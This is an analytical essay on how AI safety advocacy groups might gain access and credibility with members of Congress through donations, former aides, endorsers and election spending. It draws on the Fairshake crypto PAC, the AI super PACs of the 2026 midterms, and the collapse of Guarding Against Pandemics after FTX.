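The second row compares 8 of the 64 offices with 3 of the 127. A gap as large as the one in the second row would arise by chance less than once in a hundred times, and so would the gap in the third. The gap for members alone is less certain (p = 0.07), and the small gap in whether the group got any meeting could easily be due to chance. Using the word "donors" therefore got the group meetings with more senior people, but not clearly more meetings.

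Staffers in the survey experiment described earlier were no more willing to meet donors than constituents. The offices that received CREDO's emails behaved differently, and their behavior is better evidence than staffers' answers about what they would do.

The experiment does not show whether offices believed the donors. Only nine members co-sponsored the bill during the study, in equal shares across the two groups, and several of their offices had never answered the email. Offices may also have read the word "donors" as a sign that CREDO cared more about this bill. The treatment was mild compared with handing a legislator a cheque in person, so large donors probably get more access than the study found.

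An AI risk group organized as a charity can't donate to candidates, but its supporters can, and a sister organization could mention this when asking for a meeting. This would work within weeks, but how long the effect would last is unknown because the experiment ended with one meeting. An advocate who gets half an hour with a chief of staff still needs to have something useful to say, and may not have met the legislative assistant who will write the memo.

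### The crypto precedent

Groups that spend on elections want more than a meeting with legislators. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, provided it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, became the model for AI companies. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building a huge fund, using it to punish candidates who oppose the industry's preferred rules, and spending freely on allies in both parties.

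In 2024 Fairshake spent about $40 million against Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat who chaired Senate Banking and was sceptical of crypto. Brown lost, and Fairshake quickly took credit. The next year Congress passed its first major crypto law, which covers digital coins tied to the dollar. Eighteen Senate Democrats voted for it.

This is the most visible change in legislators' conduct plausibly connected to such spending, but it has other explanations. President Trump had embraced crypto, Republicans controlled both chambers, and some of those Democrats had wanted a law for years. In May 2024, before Brown's defeat, the House had passed a broader crypto bill with 71 Democratic votes. Fear of such spending could still have contributed, since Fairshake had already spent about $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary that March.

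The 2026 results were much worse for Fairshake. Its spokesman said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, but White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite and only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to backing losers. Brown won his race to return to the Senate even though the industry spent $64 million to stop him.

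Ten out of 18 is close to what coin tosses would give, though several of the candidates Fairshake spent the most on were Republicans in a terrible year for Republicans, and its money may have won votes without changing results. But legislators' fear of Fairshake depends on what they believe its money can do, and White argues that its hold over Congress has weakened for this reason.

Unlike trust, fear of a group's election spending remains when an aide leaves, because the new aide has read about Fairshake too. But one bad election for the group can weaken that fear in every office at once, whereas losing an aide's trust hurts it in only one office.

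### AI money in 2026

Leading the Future, the largest AI network, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the industry's super PACs as trying to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. Public First, backed by Anthropic and its staff, formed to oppose Leading the Future. Two other groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, campaigned against candidates they considered friendly to the AI industry.

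| Network | Backers or leaders | Result in the 2026 general election |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), Greg and Anna Brockman | Lost three competitive races; won safe seats and one Florida contest |
| Public First | Anthropic, Dario Amodei, Anthropic researchers | Its Democrats won; its Republicans mostly lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Led by Rob Flaherty, formerly of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy | All six candidates it opposed lost |
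| Guardrails Alliance | AI industry employees, unions of teachers and professors | All five candidates it opposed lost |

Most of these details come from *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). Trackers disagree on the total. Gage gives $72.3 million, while *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives $79 million.

The largest fight was a June congressional primary in New York, where Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, lost to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so if the purpose of opposing Bores was to scare candidates away from the issue, his defeat was an odd victory. Bores told the Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the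 Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Bores had reason to say this after losing, but it fits what happened next.

Both sides then became cautious, and by late October only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge. Leading the Future's largest expenditure in such a race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". In *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) counted nine defeats for the two industries in the first twelve competitive races called, with $74.7 million of their money spent on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side.

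The opposing groups' perfect record is less impressive than it looks. Jon Husted of Ohio was on both lists, so the eleven targets were ten people, and nine of them were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the effect of the Democratic wave. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, note that more voters named corruption and the cost of living as important than named AI. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects stronger AI laws mainly because Democrats won, not because AI decided how people voted.

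So far, little in legislators' conduct can be traced to either side's money. Congress has held no major vote on AI safety since the election. Members launched a safety caucus sixteen days after it. They might have hesitated if Leading the Future had won its three competitive races, but the founders had other reasons to act, including the summer's break-ins. A threat of spending would work on legislators who quietly decide not to sponsor a bill, and those decisions would leave no trace.

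Public First supported Scott Wiener, who won the San Francisco House seat that Nancy Pelosi is leaving. His win may matter more for standing than for fear, because groups that worked with him on California's two AI safety bills will now know a member of Congress. But they earned that relationship over several years in Sacramento, and Wiener might well have won without Public First.

### Borrowing trust from endorsers

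A new group can ask someone with an established name to vouch for it. For a conservative office, that might be a church network, a family policy institute or a veterans' organization. This can work quickly, as when Zelizer's intern got results within three weeks with a veterans' caucus backing the briefings. The citizen advocate in the later experiment was a disabled veteran but got no measurable result, so the institution's backing may be what matters, not whether the messenger resembles its members. One advocate is weak evidence, but the result suggests that a group that brings a pastor or a retired officer to the meeting still needs to persuade their organization.

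An endorsement's value depends on how selective the endorser is. Suppose a veterans' group backs 80% of the reliable groups that ask and 20% of the unreliable ones. Its endorsement multiplies an aide's odds that a newcomer is reliable by four, raising even odds to 4 to 1. Now suppose the newcomer's donors give the veterans' group a large grant, and the aide thinks a group with such a grant would back 90% of reliable newcomers and 60% of unreliable ones. The same endorsement then multiplies her odds by only 1.5, as much as a single accurate claim in the earlier example.

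Money can still pay for the slow work of building a relationship, such as sending someone to explain AI to a denomination's policy staff for a year, without paying for the conclusion the staff reach. But outsiders will find it hard to see the difference, and an opponent has little reason to point it out.

More endorsers help only if they reach their views separately. Three independent endorsements that each multiply the odds by four would raise even odds to 64 to 1. If a church, a union and a think tank all signed because they had read the same one-sentence statement by the same scientists, an aide learns much less than she would from three independent endorsements. She learns that three constituencies won't object. That political information may be what she wanted, but it isn't evidence that the claim is true.

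### Guarding Against Pandemics

The fastest attempt to buy standing in Congress on a catastrophic risk ended in bankruptcy court. Gabriel Bankman-Fried, a former aide to a Democratic congressman, founded Guarding Against Pandemics to lobby for spending on pandemic prevention. Its main backer was his brother Sam, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The group used most of the methods described above. Its founder had experience in Congress, and it had ties to a very large political donor, hired lobbyists, and had a townhouse near the Capitol for entertaining, which cost about $3.3 million.

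The group had trouble even while it still had money. In 2021 it asked Congress to put $30 billion for pandemic prevention into President Biden's main domestic spending bill. Negotiators cut the pandemic funding heavily, and the whole bill then died in the Senate. The group's abundant access didn't protect its request, but this shows little about its standing, because the group was new and much older lobbies also lost money in the same negotiations.

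In 2022 a related super PAC, Protect Our Future, spent more than $10 million on Carrick Flynn, a researcher and first-time candidate in a Democratic primary for a new Oregon House seat. Hispanic Democrats in Congress, who were supporting Andrea Salinas, protested when a super PAC close to House Democratic leaders also spent about $1 million on Flynn. Salinas won with about twice Flynn's share of the vote. She and her allies had no earlier grievance against pandemic prevention advocates, but first encountered them as opponents in the race.

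FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Gabriel Bankman-Fried soon stepped down, the money stopped, and politicians who had taken FTX donations hurried to give them away. His group's name had helped it get meetings in October, but by December an aide would not want to meet with it. Prosecutors later said that Sam Bankman-Fried had used more than $100 million of customers' money for political donations, and a jury convicted him of fraud in 2023.

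Pandemic preparedness fared better than the group did. Six weeks after FTX's bankruptcy, Congress passed the PREVENT Pandemics Act as part of a government funding law. The act created a permanent White House office for pandemic preparedness, though it provided far less than $30 billion. Senators Patty Murray and Richard Burr, the Democrat and Republican who led the Senate health committee, had been working on the bill all year, and FTX's collapse didn't damage their own standing.

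The damage to related groups also seems to have been smaller than many people feared. FTX entities had given the Center for AI Safety about $6.5 million in 2022, and FTX's new managers later sought records of the payments. About half a year after the collapse, Akash still got dozens of meetings with emails that named the Center. Aides may not have known about the FTX connection, or may not have cared. Either way, the Center lost little access, though no one measured its credibility.

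The primary is a better guide than the collapse to what usually happens. Most donors don't turn out to be criminals, and the primary went wrong while the money was still available, for reasons that could apply to any large donor. The collapse mainly shows how much a group risks by depending on one person. A group with ten equal donors loses only a tenth of its budget if one is disgraced, and it can tell an aide so. Guarding Against Pandemics couldn't say this because it depended on one person.

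### Visible money and richer opponents

Some advocates think their movement should stay out of elections because visible political spending makes everything else the movement says look like part of a campaign. Others reply that the industry spends far more, and that the movement will lose if it refuses to compete.

The reply is right about the sums spent on lobbying. According to Transformer, Meta spent $26 million last year, Google spent $16.5 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI spent $6 million combined. The total is about 30 times the $1.6 million a year that the Center for AI Policy needed to stay open, though Meta and Google also lobby on many other subjects.

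It is wrong about the 2026 elections, at least on reported figures. By Gage's count, groups favouring AI safety or opposing the industry spent $44.4 million on candidates, and the industry side spent $27.9 million. The industry's true total may be higher. Leading the Future began with about $100 million and ended with just over $20 million, so unless much of the original sum was only pledged, a lot of money went to things other than reported spending on candidates. Bot Mutiny reports that the network routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, which a watchdog alleges broke disclosure rules.

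Whatever the true totals, the reply mostly answers a different worry. A rival fund may help stop industry money from frightening legislators, because a member who fears one side can count on support from the other. But the objection is that a charity's funding makes people less likely to believe it, and Meta's $26 million doesn't make the charity's donors less conspicuous. The reply helps only if an aide discounts everyone for their funding, because that aide has no reason to discount the charity more than the rest.

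Anthropic's role makes this harder because it is both the best-known backer of Public First and an AI company whose competitors new rules might hurt. An aide who hears a safety group ask for strict rules may reasonably wonder whose interests are involved. Anthropic has tried to limit the problem by barring Public First's nonprofit from using Anthropic's gifts in elections. This probably reassures lawyers more than aides, since a gift that covers a group's research costs frees up more of its other money for campaigns.

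The groups are also less separate in practice than on their tax forms. Carson leads ARI, which tries to persuade senators of both parties, and he also speaks for Public First, which spends money to elect or defeat candidates. Public First deliberately backed Republicans as well as Democrats, but trackers put it under the same "pro-safety" label as the two groups that celebrated the defeat of nine Republicans. An aide to a Republican who narrowly survived may not look into the difference. *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reports that Guardrails Action warned politicians in an October letter that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they didn't commit to safety rules. When a research charity asks the same politicians for a meeting in January, they may not distinguish it from Guardrails Action.

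Hiding its funding would hurt a new group more than disclosing it. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) appeared as an Axios headline three weeks before the election, so offices already know about the spending. A group that tells an aide who funds it before she asks is at least the source of an accurate and somewhat awkward fact. In Morris's terms, that is a statement against the group's expected bias, the kind that raises a reputation.

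### Which parts are for sale

The evidence on how quickly a new organization can buy standing, and how long that standing lasts, is uneven. Kalla and Broockman directly measured the effect of the donor label, but the entries for endorsers and fellows are closer to informed guesses.

| Purchase | What it mainly brings | How fast | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former aides | Access, and credibility attached to the person | At once, apart from the one-year ban for senior aides at their old office | While the hire and the contacts both stay |
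| Fellows | A reader inside the office who understands the subject; little standing for the funder | Months | Until the fellow leaves government |
| Donations | Meetings with more senior people | Weeks | Unknown beyond the first meeting |
| Election spending | Fear, and sometimes a friendly member | One election | Until the money starts losing |
| Endorsers | A hearing, and credibility on the point they endorse | Weeks once they agree | As long as the endorser is respected and looks independent |

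A new organization can clearly buy access, and cheaply. It can also spend money to make legislators fear it, but this is very expensive and doesn't work reliably. It can buy credibility indirectly, through people and institutions that earned it elsewhere, and ARI's first two years suggest that this can take a new organization further than the claim that credibility accumulates slowly implies. None of the cases here involves an organization that bought its own record of being right.

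Money can speed that up only so far. If an aide checked one of a group's claims every month instead of every two months, as in the earlier example, ten checks would take ten months. With 30% of aides leaving each year, about 74% would still be there at the end, compared with 55% at the slower pace. A donor could pay for twice as many analysts and testable forecasts, but the aide would still have the same twenty minutes, and she will check more claims only if more of them concern something her boss has to decide that week.
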